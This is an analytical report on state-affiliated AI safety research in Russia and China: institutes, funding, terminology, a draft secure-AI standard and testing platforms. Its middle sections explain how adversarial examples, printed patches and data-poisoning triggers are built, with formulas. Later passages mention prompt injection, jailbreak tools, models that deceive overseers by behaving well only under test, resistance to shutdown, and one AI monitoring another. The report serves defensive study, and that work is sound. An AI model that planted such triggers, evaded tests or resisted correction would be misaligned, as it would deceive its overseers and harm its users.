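# Safety research in state-affiliated AI institutes under sanctions and technological decoupling

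## The institutes, their sponsors and the words they use

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems fail, how people attack or misuse them, and how developers can keep them doing what people intend. Much of the best-known work comes from companies, universities and government bodies in the United States and Britain. Other governments, including those of Russia and China, also fund it. A good deal of the work in those two countries takes place in state-affiliated institutes, which are research bodies that a government founded, mainly funds or directs, even if they publish papers as a university does. The term covers organisations as different as a Moscow software institute that earns part of its income from contracts with private firms and a think tank inside a Chinese ministry.

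Foreign governments, chiefly that of the United States, restrict dealings with many of these institutes. Sanctions forbid dealings with particular people and organisations, or with whole sectors of a country's economy. US persons may generally not deal with anyone on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (the SDN List). Export controls limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. Decoupling is the broader, deliberate separation of two countries' technology, supply chains and research, and the restricted country often promotes it too. In a talk on cryptography and technological independence, *Криптография и технологическая независимость*, Aleksandr Shoytov, a Russian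 deputy minister for digital development, listed sanctions on equipment, cancelled foreign software licences and the replacement of foreign security products with Russian ones among the main information-security events of 2022.

Governments that want common rules for advanced AI, or want to check that a rival follows them, need to know what the other side's researchers mean by "safe", whom they answer to and what they are free to disclose.

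### Russia: a software institute and its sponsors

The Russian case centres on the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS). The computer scientist Viktor Ivannikov founded it in January 1994, and for most of its history it has worked on compilers, operating systems and tools that find faults in code. Its technology catalogue, *Сборник технологий* (2024), lists its funding sources as contracts with Russian and foreign companies, the science ministry, Academy programmes, and grants from the Russian Science Foundation and the Foundation for Advanced Research Projects, which backs defence work. More than 200 companies use its tools. The security firm Kaspersky is one of its main long-term partners. Samsung opened a joint laboratory there in 2009, and Huawei did the same in 2019. The institute's managers compare their model to research laboratories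 at Stanford and MIT and to Germany's Fraunhofer institutes.

AI safety research came to Russia's state-affiliated institutes through a grant competition. In July 2021 the Russian government set aside 5.4 billion roubles for AI research centres, according to Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021). The Ministry of Economic Development supervised the competition and the government's Analytical Center ran it. The organisers named 14 research areas in advance, one of which included tools for analysing and verifying AI systems. In October a group of 16 experts under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko chose six winners, each eligible for up to 1 billion roubles (about $14 million) through 2024, according to ICT.Moscow's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021). One winner, ISP RAS, opened the Research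 Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence.

"Trusted AI" (доверенный ИИ) is the official Russian term for AI that its makers have shown to resist attack and error, with security as its core. The centre's founding paper, *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* (Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2022), describes two lines of work that are meant to converge. One produces requirements and state standards. The other, which is the centre's job, builds the tools needed to put those standards into practice. The paper's 20 authors came from eight institutions, including Moscow State University. Its English abstract, *Trusted artificial intelligence* (2022), mistakenly places the centre at the Institute for Systems Analysis.

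Some other Russian institutions recur in this field. Skoltech, a science and technology university in Moscow, won a centre in 2021, and its researchers also worked on the ISP RAS programme. HSE University (the Higher School of Economics) was another winner and now runs a state-supported centre for making large models cheaper to train and use. At least one author of the founding paper was affiliated with both Skoltech and AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Moscow. AIRI's work was shown at a "Russian AI Center" booth at the World AI Conference in China in July 2026, according to AI Alliance (2026), a Russian industry association.

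The state renewed the scheme in June 2025. HSE's *AI Research Centre* page lists seven winners, again including ISP RAS. Skoltech (2025) reported that each winner gets about 301 million roubles for 2025 and 375 million for 2026, and that its industrial partners must contribute at least 30 per cent of the budget every year. Before inflation, these grants are close to the yearly rate of the first ones. The priorities shifted towards generative models, systems of several AI agents, and "elements of strong AI" ("strong AI" is the Russian term for systems that would reason at a human level).

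The economy ministry supplies the grant, but the security authorities have more influence over what the results are used for. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) certifies products that protect information. Since 2019 ISP RAS has been FSTEC's competence centre for secure development and for analysing the code of software that needs a certificate. FSTEC also initiated a sister centre at the institute, which looks for vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system. The institute's director, Arutyun Avetisyan (2025), in *Системное программирование и технологии создания доверенных систем*, told an audience that the trusted AI centre synchronises its results with FSTEC and that they go into state standards. In 2024 the centre's hardened version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, passed state trials and was recommended for supply to the Russian armed forces.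 In about three years, a civilian research grant had produced something the military might use, and foreign officials weighing sanctions can read about it in the institute's own catalogue.

A separate channel runs through the digital ministry and the Academy of Cryptography, a state body for research on codes. Their leadership overlaps, since Shoytov is both deputy minister and president of the Academy. With the ministry's support, the Academy, ISP RAS and the National Technology Centre for Digital Cryptography (NTC CK) set up a consortium for research on the security of AI technologies, and companies and universities have been joining it. Its groups cover threats and draft rules, testing, a register of trusted AI products, and secure development. In *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ*, Vartan Padaryan (2025), who chairs the secure development group, lists 23 participants, including the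 ministry, the Academy, the bank VTB, security firms such as Positive Technologies and InfoWatch, and universities such as HSE. A bank that may buy trusted AI, firms that may sell it and the ministry that promotes it are thus drafting the requirements together. This should make the requirements usable, but few outsiders are involved in drafting them.

This work is leading towards a register of trusted AI solutions. Ganelin, in *Тестирование технологий искусственного интеллекта*, gives the testing group's aim as testing AI products for entry in the register. The work plan, *По созданию и развитию реестра доверенных решений искусственного интеллекта* (2025), scheduled the register's concept for April 2025 and its design for December. The consortium has been piloting its tests with regional governments, and Shoytov (2025) describes the procedure in *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта*. A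 region signs a contract and a non-disclosure agreement, then completes a questionnaire about its AI systems. It hands over a model, or opens access to one, for tests on the consortium's test range. The consortium then recommends ways to close the weaknesses. The pilots cover a voice-driven phone service in Novosibirsk, video recognition on Sakhalin, and, in Tatarstan, a generative model called GosPrompt and a system that analyses photographs of farmland. The consortium is using this work and material supplied by the Academy of Cryptography to assemble a matrix of threats to critical infrastructure and state information systems.

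Who may publish depends on which of these jobs a researcher is doing. ISP RAS has a policy of open results, which the catalogue describes as an incentive for researchers and a way to promote the institute's tools. The institute either keeps the exclusive rights to its software or passes them to the open-source community, so a paying customer gets only a right of use. Avetisyan counts more than 70 papers on trusted AI in leading conferences and journals. Math-Net.Ru's *Research Center of the Trusted Artificial Intelligence ISP RAS* page lists 548 publications by 293 authors, presumably because it includes whatever the centre's affiliates write on any subject. At its next annual open conference, on 9–11 December 2026, the institute plans to present a Russian-made pipeline for secure software development, according to CNews in *На конференции ИСП РАН представят отечественный конвейер для безопасной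 разработки ПО* (2026).

Less of the work on state systems is public. The regional pilots run under non-disclosure agreements, and the Academy of Cryptography sent its 2024 proposals for security requirements to "interested" federal bodies and organisations. Foreign readers probably can't find out what the consortium found wrong with GosPrompt, although they can find out how ISP RAS attacks an image classifier.

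### China: laboratories, a ministry think tank and a network

China has no single counterpart to the Moscow centre. After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes (AISIs) in 2023, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, foreign analysts looked for Chinese equivalents. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists several candidates, none of which performs all the functions of an AISI.

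The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the institute closest to government. IAPS describes it as a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, while *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, calls it a "non-state public institution" under that ministry. Under either description, it answers to the ministry but is not a regulator. It tests models on a platform called Fangsheng and leads an industry alliance that IAPS thinks gives it a good deal of influence over Chinese AI companies.

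Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support Chinese industry and produce technical advances. Although safety is not its stated focus, it has published widely used tests of model safety and, more recently, reports on the risks of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) also develops advanced AI. It has contributed to safety less through its own research than by hosting safety sessions at its yearly conference and taking part in dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. BAAI is on the US Entity List (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

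City governments have also set up AI safety institutes. Beijing launched the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) in September 2024, led by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned the UN Security Council about extinction risks from AI. Singer and colleagues compare it to a municipal AISI and believe it evaluates Chinese models. Shanghai had set up a similar body two months earlier, but Concordia AI found no news of its activity afterwards.

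On funding, IAPS describes Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI as "government-backed", which is much less specific than the rouble figures for the Russian centres. Tasks come partly from ministries and partly from party guidance. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets domestic goals for about five years, called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, and research bodies followed that guidance. Singer and colleagues observe that university presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national aims, and that professors also pass ideas up to the leadership.

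None of this has stopped Chinese researchers from publishing. Concordia AI counted about seven papers a month on frontier AI safety from Chinese institutions in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. Over the last seven months of 2024, the number of groups with a steady output rose from 11 to 24, and most of the increase came from university laboratories. At least three government-backed institutions had released safety tests for frontier models. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of some of these tests are unclear to outsiders.

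In February 2025 China gave its own answer to the foreign AISIs. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, under the description "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists eight members:

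- BAAI
- CAICT
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

CCID is the surprising inclusion. It is under the industry ministry, has little to do with AI and runs testing services for the military industry. Singer and colleagues guess that its role is to provide administrative support, or to argue for development against the advocates of safety.

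The members keep their own identities and work. As of mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget behind the association, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's telephone number and address are at Tsinghua, and its website is only in English. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks of existing bodies, but CnAISDA's tie to government is less usual. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a Tsinghua research centre, wrote that the association began "with government support", but nobody has said publicly which department gave it. Singer and colleagues suggest the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, as one possibility. DigiChina saw no clear sign of a formal government office, though some members sit under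 ministries and the state supervises all of them.

CnAISDA was left as a loose network because several groups, with rival websites, were competing during 2024 to become China's AISI, and a network spared the leadership from choosing among them. Even so, Beijing-AISI is not on the membership list, although Zeng's academic institution, the Institute of Automation, is. Zeng had also shown the United Nations a slide about such a network months before the launch. A foreign institute that reached an agreement with CnAISDA would still have to ask which member would carry it out and whether the ministries felt bound by it.

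### Safety, security, trust and alignment

The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development first. Singer and colleagues interpret the difference as a matter of audience, with safety emphasized for foreigners and development for domestic readers.

The word for safety in that name, *anquan* (安全), also means security, as does the Russian *bezopasnost* (безопасность). English has separate words for safety, the absence of accidents, and security, protection against attackers. Russian and Chinese writers who need the distinction add a qualifier. ISP RAS recommends one of its verification tools to companies that need both "informational" and "functional" *bezopasnost*, and gives software for aircraft and nuclear power stations as examples. Chinese compounds include *wangluo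 anquan* (cybersecurity) and *guojia anquan* (national security).

Without the qualifier, a translator has to guess whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". Singer and colleagues print CnAISDA's launch document in both Chinese and English. In the English version, the fifth point includes a request that governments improve AI "safety, controllability, and reliability", and the next sentence proposes "AI security research networks". The Chinese has *anquan* both times. The choice of English word can also mark a change of policy. Concordia AI noticed that the official English text of the Third Plenum decision used "safety" for AI where translations of some earlier documents had "security".

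CAICT published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before the present international safety community had formed. Xi Jinping also regularly speaks of balancing development against security. For several years the most pressing kind of AI *anquan* was "content security", which meant keeping a model's output from disturbing the information environment that the party manages. A Chinese official and a British one could agree that a model needs an *anquan* test but mean quite different tests.

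"Trusted" is also difficult to translate. English-speaking security engineers call a component trusted if the system's protection depends on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that dependence. Russian *doverennyy* is literally "trusted", but Russian institutions also use it to translate "trustworthy". In November 2021 the Presidium, the governing body of the Russian Academy of Sciences, put the English word "trustworthy" in brackets after *doverennyy* in *Искусственный интеллект в контексте информационной безопасности* (2021). It set the term beside "friendly" AI and explained the idea as goodwill towards humans.

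Avetisyan uses the word in both a narrow and a wide sense within one talk. For ordinary software, a footnote equates trust with *bezopasnost*. For AI, cybersecurity is "only part" of it, and the rest concerns the honesty of generative models and the manipulation of public opinion. Avetisyan adds that trusting AI is not enough and that people need to know why they trust it. This is about as close as the Russian term comes to "trustworthy". The official definition, which entered Russia's national AI strategy by presidential decree in February 2024, is also wide. Trusted AI technologies must meet *bezopasnost* standards, follow principles of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics, and exclude harm to people and their rights or damage to the interests of society and the state. The clause about the interests of society and the state would let an official treat an unwelcome political answer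 as a failure of trust. In practice, most of the work has been on security. The centre's 2022 programme was largely about faults in machine-learning libraries, adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model gets them wrong) and hidden triggers in trained models. It also included methods for explaining a model's decisions.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Chinese researchers call it *duiqi* (对齐), "lining up", often with the word for "value" in front. Concordia AI found that most Chinese frontier safety papers were about alignment and robustness. Official texts more often use *kekong* (可控), "controllable", as in the launch document's formula "safe, controllable, and reliable". The two ideas overlap, but people can stop a controllable system even when its aims are wrong, and alignment is meant to make that seldom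 necessary.

Russian has no settled word for "alignment". Writers use *vyravnivanie* ("levelling" or "lining up"), *soglasovanie* ("bringing into agreement") or the borrowing *elaynment*, none of which has the official standing of *doverennyy*. Avetisyan's talk quotes the 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk and others asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems and called for AI to become, among other things, "aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". The Russian version translates "aligned" as *neprotivorechivyy* ("free of contradictions") and "trustworthy" as *doverennyy*, and omits "loyal".

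Russian officials talk about losing control of AI, but mostly in connection with infrastructure. In a 2025 talk, Shoytov divided the threats into two columns, "fears" and "concrete risks". The fears include AI that changes its own algorithms without outside control, and the first concrete risk listed is loss of control over critical infrastructure.

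## Russia: trusted AI as secure software development

The reasoning behind Russia's trusted AI programme starts with ordinary software. Avetisyan's *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* (2024), an article based on a December 2023 talk to the Academy of Sciences, begins with the history of computers, operating systems and bugs. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has nearly two billion lines of code. Among machine-learning libraries, PyTorch has more than 7 million lines and TensorFlow more than 10 million. In code this large, it is very hard to tell a programmer's mistake from a deliberately planted flaw. Avetisyan's example is Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read unencrypted passwords from a server's memory. The faulty version came out in March 2012. Nobody found the bug for two years, and by then half a million websites were vulnerable.

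Developers have to fix a flaw whether it is an accident or sabotage, so a defender gains little by asking what the programmer intended if nobody can tell the two apart. Firewalls and antivirus programs don't solve the problem, because the flaw is inside the software they protect. Avetisyan therefore wants developers to remove as many flaws as they can before release and make the rest hard to exploit. ISP RAS has worked on tools for this since 2002. The approach suits a country that relies on foreign code and suspects foreign intelligence services of studying it.

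Programmers can check the code that trains and runs a neural network with the usual tools. But the network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the weights depend on the data. Someone can corrupt the data, or hide unwanted behaviour in a model that other people then download. Avetisyan concludes that the methods used for ordinary software can't fully check a model, because the information that matters isn't in the executable code.

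The article also argues that "strong AI" is in the very distant future because the methods for building it don't exist. It describes present AI as a complicated technology without *subyektnost*, which means roughly that it isn't an agent in its own right.

These views determine most of the research agenda. It covers dangers that a person could cause, by mistake or on purpose, and that can enter through code, data or weights. It largely excludes a model that learns the wrong goal without anyone's interference and then pursues it competently. The agenda depends heavily on the claim about strong AI, which has held up worst of these views. Russia's own grant competition made "elements of strong AI" a priority in June 2025, 15 months after the article appeared.

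ISP RAS is not quite consistent about how closely secure AI development resembles that of ordinary software. Avetisyan writes that existing methods apply to AI only in part. Padaryan (February 2025), in an earlier talk also called *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ*, headed a slide with the claim that everything was developing just as it had for software without AI. That claim is more accurate for institutions than for techniques, since standards, certificates and testing tools are developing much as they did for ordinary software.

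### Attacks on a model's input

An adversarial example exploits the same quantity that developers use in training. They compute a loss J, a number that measures how wrong the network is on a given input, and adjust the weights θ to bring J down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input x to push J up:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here y is the right answer, and the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction and rate at which J changes with each input value. The attacker keeps only its signs, so every value moves up or down by the same small step ε. Avetisyan's version also clips each value to between 0 and 1 so the result is still a valid image. To steer the model towards a particular wrong answer, the attacker computes the gradient for that answer and subtracts the step.

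A linear model shows why such small steps are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.5 or −0.5, adds up the results and classifies the picture as a panda if the total is above zero. The attacker sets ε at 0.01, lowers every input with a positive weight by that amount and raises every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so 1,000 changes lower it by 5, and a picture that scored 2 now scores −3. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, its confidence in "panda" drops from 88 per cent to 5 per cent, although no input moved by more than a hundredth of its range.

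Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16, because the changes to individual inputs mostly cancel out. With 100,000 inputs, roughly the number in a small colour photograph, the attack would shift the score by 500 and the noise by about 1.6.

Many deep networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. Avetisyan reproduces a well-known case in which a network was 57.7 per cent confident that a picture showed a panda. After a change with ε = 0.007, too small for people to see, it was 99.3 per cent confident that the picture showed a gibbon. A stronger version of the attack takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and keeps the total change within ε.

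Outside the laboratory, an attacker usually can't alter every pixel a camera records, but can use a printed patch instead. The attacker searches for a single pattern that lowers the average probability of the right answer across many pictures, positions, sizes and angles. On a T-shirt, such a pattern can stop a vision system from detecting the wearer. The ISP RAS centre trained a system further so that it still recognises people in these T-shirts, which is useful for driverless cars and street surveillance. The article gives no error rates for this defence and reports no trial against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker is harder to defend against because they can design a new pattern against the retrained system.

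Secrecy offers limited protection. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one model also fools another. An attacker can therefore build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target. For this reason, Avetisyan rejects the idea that closed systems are safe. The same reasoning weakens any argument that a model will be secure because it is Russian-made and its weights never leave the country.

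### Hidden triggers

Data poisoning takes place earlier, before or during training. In the simplest form the attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some of the training pictures and gives those pictures a false label. The poisoned model then minimises a mixture of two losses:

(1 − λ) · L(F(x; θ), y) + λ · L(F(x + t; θ), y_T)

F is the model, L the loss, t the trigger and y_T the answer the attacker wants. The term multiplied by 1 − λ keeps the model accurate on clean pictures, and the term multiplied by λ trains it to give y_T when the trigger is present. A buyer who tests the model on clean pictures will find that it works well, because it fails only when the trigger is present.

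A subtler attack leaves all the labels correct. In the example that Avetisyan gives, the attacker wants a model to call a certain dog a fish. The attacker starts from an ordinary fish picture b and looks for a picture x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the picture of the dog and f(x) stands for the features the network extracts from a picture x. The result still looks like a fish, and a person checking the data would agree with its label, but its features are close to the dog's. Training on it makes the network classify the region of feature space around the dog as "fish".

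An attacker needs to corrupt only a small share of the data. In the talk that described the regional pilots, Shoytov put the share at 0.001 per cent and called this proven. No single figure can hold for every model and attack, but the general point is right, and it makes checking a large dataset by hand largely impractical.

The article describes two defences. One removes neurons that are seldom active, because these are the most likely to encode the trigger. The other finds the trigger with explanation methods, which show what part of a picture decided the model's answer. It then cuts the trigger out and has a generative model fill in the gap. The first defence fails if the trigger uses neurons that are often active, and the second if the trigger is spread thinly over the whole picture. Both come from foreign papers, and ISP RAS is developing its own algorithms against poisoning that people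 can't see.

The risk of poisoning also supports the political case for domestic models. A Russian company that downloads a foreign model can't prove that it is clean, so a security official has grounds to prefer a domestic one. But the domestic model may not be clean either, since its developers probably took some of their data from the same internet.

### Federated learning and watermarks

Some of the centre's work concerns federated learning, which trains models on data that its owners are not allowed to share, such as medical records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a server. The server combines the changes and sends back the updated model, and the cycle repeats. The data can be split "horizontally", as when hospitals hold heart traces from different patients, or "vertically", as when a clinic and a bank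 hold different facts about the same people.

According to Avetisyan, sending all these updates can take up to 95 per cent of training time. A group led by the mathematician Aleksandr Gasnikov reduces this communication by compressing the messages, skipping some rounds and temporarily simplifying the model. Part of the mathematics comes from work on high-dimensional geometry in the 1970s by Boris Kashin, a member of the Academy. The article claims that the methods cut communication by a factor of up to 15 and training time by a factor of up to 5.

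The two figures are consistent if communication initially takes about 86 per cent of the time. Both are best cases, and they come from papers mainly about optimisation theory. The work is good by international standards, and some of it appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It makes AI more private and cheaper to train. It has little to do with keeping AI under control, and it creates another opportunity for poisoning, because a dishonest participant can send corrupted updates.

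Watermarking puts a hidden mark into a text, picture, dataset or model so that somebody can identify it later. Avetisyan expected Russia to follow the United States in requiring marks on AI-generated content, and wanted Russian technology to be ready. Model owners can also mark a network by planting a harmless trigger in it. If a competitor's model gives the same odd answer to the same odd input, it is probably a copy. Attackers use the same technique to poison models. Padaryan also describes marks for datasets, which help establish whether somebody trained a network on the marked data.

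ISP RAS's watermarking system, DocMarking, marks documents so that an organisation can trace a leak, even from a photograph of a screen. Padaryan says it is meant to counter anonymity when documents leak. It would identify an industrial spy and a whistleblower equally well. The Russian material on trusted AI lists it under "humanitarian problems".

### The draft standard

In 2024 Avetisyan said that no country had generally accepted methods for developing secure AI. By 2026 ISP RAS had written a draft on secure AI development for FSTEC's technical committee on information protection. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026) presented it on 13 May in *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ*. The draft extends GOST R 56939-2024, the national standard for developing secure software of any kind.

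The draft treats an AI product as a model together with the software around it. That software includes the programs that run the model, filters that restrict its behaviour, connections to databases and search engines, and any AI agents built on top. Training code counts as part of the product only if customers are meant to train the model themselves. Otherwise the developer has to secure the training environment but doesn't deliver it.

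Several existing processes have new requirements. Under process 5.3, developers must write security requirements for the model as a separate object, protect it against known attacks and arrange for continuous monitoring once it is in use. Threat modelling, under process 5.7, must now account for attacks specific to AI. Process 5.19 now includes simulated attacks by testers and a check of the model's quality.

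Two processes are new:

- **Process 5.26, managing datasets.** Its aim is to stop anyone from compromising a model by manipulating its data. Developers must protect the systems that store the data, analyse the dataset with suitable tools, have more than one person label the same items, and keep written rules and reports.
- **Process 5.27, secure training.** Its aim is to keep the training environment from introducing flaws. Developers must protect that environment, use trusted machine-learning frameworks, build in defences during training and set measures of training quality.

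Padaryan and colleagues justify the draft on the principle that legal rules for AI should require only what existing technology can check. They observe that people already ignore proposals for self-regulation that lack clear criteria and tools. The principle is sensible, since an inspector can find out whether a company analysed its dataset but has no way to check a rule that "the system must be ethical". But it also leaves out of the standard any danger for which nobody has a tool, however serious, so the people who decide which tools to build also decide, in effect, which dangers the standard covers.

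The draft covers generative as well as predictive AI, and one developer has already tried it. In May 2026 its authors called their plans for its adoption by the end of the year "optimistic".

### Frameworks and the testing platform

ISP RAS already makes the "trusted frameworks" of process 5.27. TrustTorch and TrustFlow are versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow that the institute has put through its secure-development methods. Its analysers scan the code for suspicious patterns and run the programs on large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they crash. The team also examines libraries the frameworks depend on, such as those for handling images and video, and has published the errors it found. According to Padaryan (February 2025), the platform built around the frameworks avoids pickle, a common Python format for saving models. Opening a pickle file can run code on the user's computer,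 so a downloaded model may contain malware.

This work is worthwhile, and foreign users of the same libraries benefit when ISP RAS publishes a bug. But the work secures only the code, so TrustTorch would run a poisoned model just as PyTorch does.

The institute's Trusted AI Platform is for testing the model itself. The roadmap in Padaryan and colleagues shows the order of development. As of May 2026, the developers had marked everything in its first three rows as complete.

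| Quarter | Tests and defences | Types of model |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Test for adversarial examples | Classifying images, tables and time series; predicting numbers from tables |
| Q4 2025 | Tests for privacy attacks and for poisoning | Dividing images into regions; finding objects in images |
| Q1 2026 | Defences against adversarial examples | Classifying video |
| Q2 2026 (planned) | Defences against privacy attacks and poisoning | Classifying text |
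| Q3 2026 (planned) | Test for inputs unlike the training data | Forecasting time series |

The right-hand column does not include language models. The nearest entry is text classification, or sorting texts into categories such as spam and not spam. A chatbot, or an agent that writes code and sends email, needs different tests from a text classifier. The institute does list a tool for controlling the output of large language models among those connected to the platform. It also evaluates such models with SLAVA and GRACE-LLM, which largely cover answers on history, politics and society.

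A list of tools from a year earlier shows the same order of priorities. Padaryan reported that ISP RAS was developing its own tools for attacks on classifiers, data poisoning and bias in data. It was also working on "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model waste computing power. For jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its rules, the list includes two foreign open-source tools, Garak and JailbreakBench, and no Russian replacement in progress. For "ethics" it includes another foreign tool, DeepEval. The institute said it planned to replace open-source tools gradually with trusted versions, and it had begun with tools for the models it knew best.

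This order is reasonable because the Russian state uses a lot of image recognition, and because testers can measure an attack on a classifier against a known right answer. But by 2026, safety researchers elsewhere were worried mostly about language models and agents. The draft standard mentions agents, but work on the platform meant to support it had not yet reached spam filters.

### Threat lists and regional pilots

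The wider consortium set out to list possible threats. Shoytov reported in May 2025 that one member, the security firm Gazinformservice, had drawn up a matrix of 61 threats that arise in developing software with machine-learning models, along with 141 available solutions. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, published a model of 70 threats. It covers generative and predictive AI, from data collection to the link between a finished model and other programs. According to Padaryan (February 2025), FSTEC's official database had only five entries on AI, numbers 218 to 222, and the agency was revising and extending them.

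The matrix has more than two solutions for every threat, which sounds reassuring. The count gives no idea of how well they work, and a threat such as poisoning can have several partial remedies and no cure. Shoytov sorts attacks on AI into five kinds, loosely following a list by OWASP, an international software-security group:

- injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions
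- infection with malicious code
- evasion by adversarial examples
- poisoning
- extraction of data through repeated queries

Every one of these has an attacker.

The regional pilots are meant to show which threats matter in practice. Whenever the consortium finds a new threat on its test range, it adds the threat to the threat model for that system. If no solution exists, the consortium develops one and tests it before making recommendations. The last step is to draft documents for moving state and municipal information systems to trusted AI. Moscow, the surrounding Moscow region and Nizhny Novgorod also work with the consortium.

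Three of the four pilot systems recognise speech or images, and the tests ISP RAS has built are close to suitable for testing them. Tatarstan's GosPrompt is the more interesting trial, because a civil servant who relies on a generative model can make mistakes that no classifier test would catch.

### Gaps in the published research

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI study some problems that involve no attacker. A model may deceive its overseers, for instance by behaving well only when it detects a test. It may learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations, which is called goal misgeneralisation. It may also become able to resist correction and shutdown.

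None of the first 105 titles in ISP RAS's *Publications during 2025* mentions deception, goal misgeneralisation or loss of control, though titles are only a partial check on whether the institute works on these problems. Several of the papers are about attacks. One models scenarios of damage to the integrity of machine-learning models, another creates adversarial examples against a model whose internals the attacker can't see, and a third removes adversarial changes from images before software judges their quality. Alekseevskaia, Khaibullin and Turdakov defend language models against hostile prompts by paraphrasing them, because an attack that depends on exact wording may fail once it is reworded.

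This is weak evidence about Russia as a whole. All 105 papers appeared in the institute's own *Proceedings*, which also publishes work on turbulence, Turkic names for jewellery and Aboriginal English. The trusted AI centre sends its best papers to international conferences. Researchers at AIRI or the universities may also have different interests, and a title can leave out much of what a paper covers. The list does support the narrower claim that the institute's journal reflects the same priorities as its tools and draft standard.

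Existing work on finding hidden triggers inside a network could also help researchers detect deception, because a model with a hidden trigger and a deceptive model both pass their tests and misbehave later. The search would differ, though, since a poisoner's trigger is usually a small patch or phrase, whereas a deceptive model could react to any sign that it was no longer being tested. The platform's planned test for inputs unlike the training data is also relevant to goal misgeneralisation, but it would only flag unfamiliar inputs, not show what goal the model was pursuing when it received them.

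### Russian scientists on loss of control

Senior Russian scientists publicly disagree about loss of control of AI more than the research programme suggests. Most of their recent remarks come from short interviews with state media, which leave little room to argue a position.

Avetisyan's position follows from the premises of 2024. If AI has no agency, people lose control when they delegate too much or trust too easily. Speakers from the institute therefore insist, as Padaryan (February 2025) did, that AI must not make the final decision where life or health depends on it. By December 2026 Avetisyan sounded more worried, though about people using AI to deceive others. In *Академик РАН назвал новую опасность развития ИИ*, Moscow 24 (2026) quoted Avetisyan's warning that people can no longer trust their own senses because of AI, and that approaches to security need revising.

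In September 2026, Gennady Krasnikov, the president of the Academy, told Sputnik Serbia (2026), in *Вештачку интелигенцију више неће контролисати човек?*, that people will find AI harder and harder to control. He proposed having one AI control another, perhaps with a third joining in. Researchers elsewhere are pursuing similar ideas, in which one model monitors another. Krasnikov also called for careful study of vulnerabilities in the frameworks beneath language models, which is what the ISP RAS programme does.

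Avetisyan's own article raises a problem for the proposal. An adversarial input that transfers from one model to another may fool both the supervisor and the system it supervises. If two supervisors each miss one dangerous action in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if they were trained on similar data and tend to miss the same actions, they may both miss nearly one in ten. The scheme therefore depends on making the supervisors different enough, and Krasnikov didn't say how to do that.

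Aleksandr Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI systems at ITMO University in St Petersburg, thinks fears of losing control of AI are unfounded. Kugaevskikh told RT (2026) in *Эксперт Кугаевских: нейросети останутся под контролем человека* that AI is a tool for solving problems, and that even an AI that improves itself has no self-awareness and sets no goals of its own. In Kugaevskikh's view, developers who ask for a slowdown are probably trying to get ahead of competitors and limit their number by law. Aleksandr Kononov of the Academy's Institute for Systems Analysis also opposes holding AI back over possible risks, but does not question the developers' motives. Kononov would rather look for ways to make AI safer, as RT (2026) reported in *Футуролог Кононов: развитие ИИ нужно делать безопасным, а не тормозить*.

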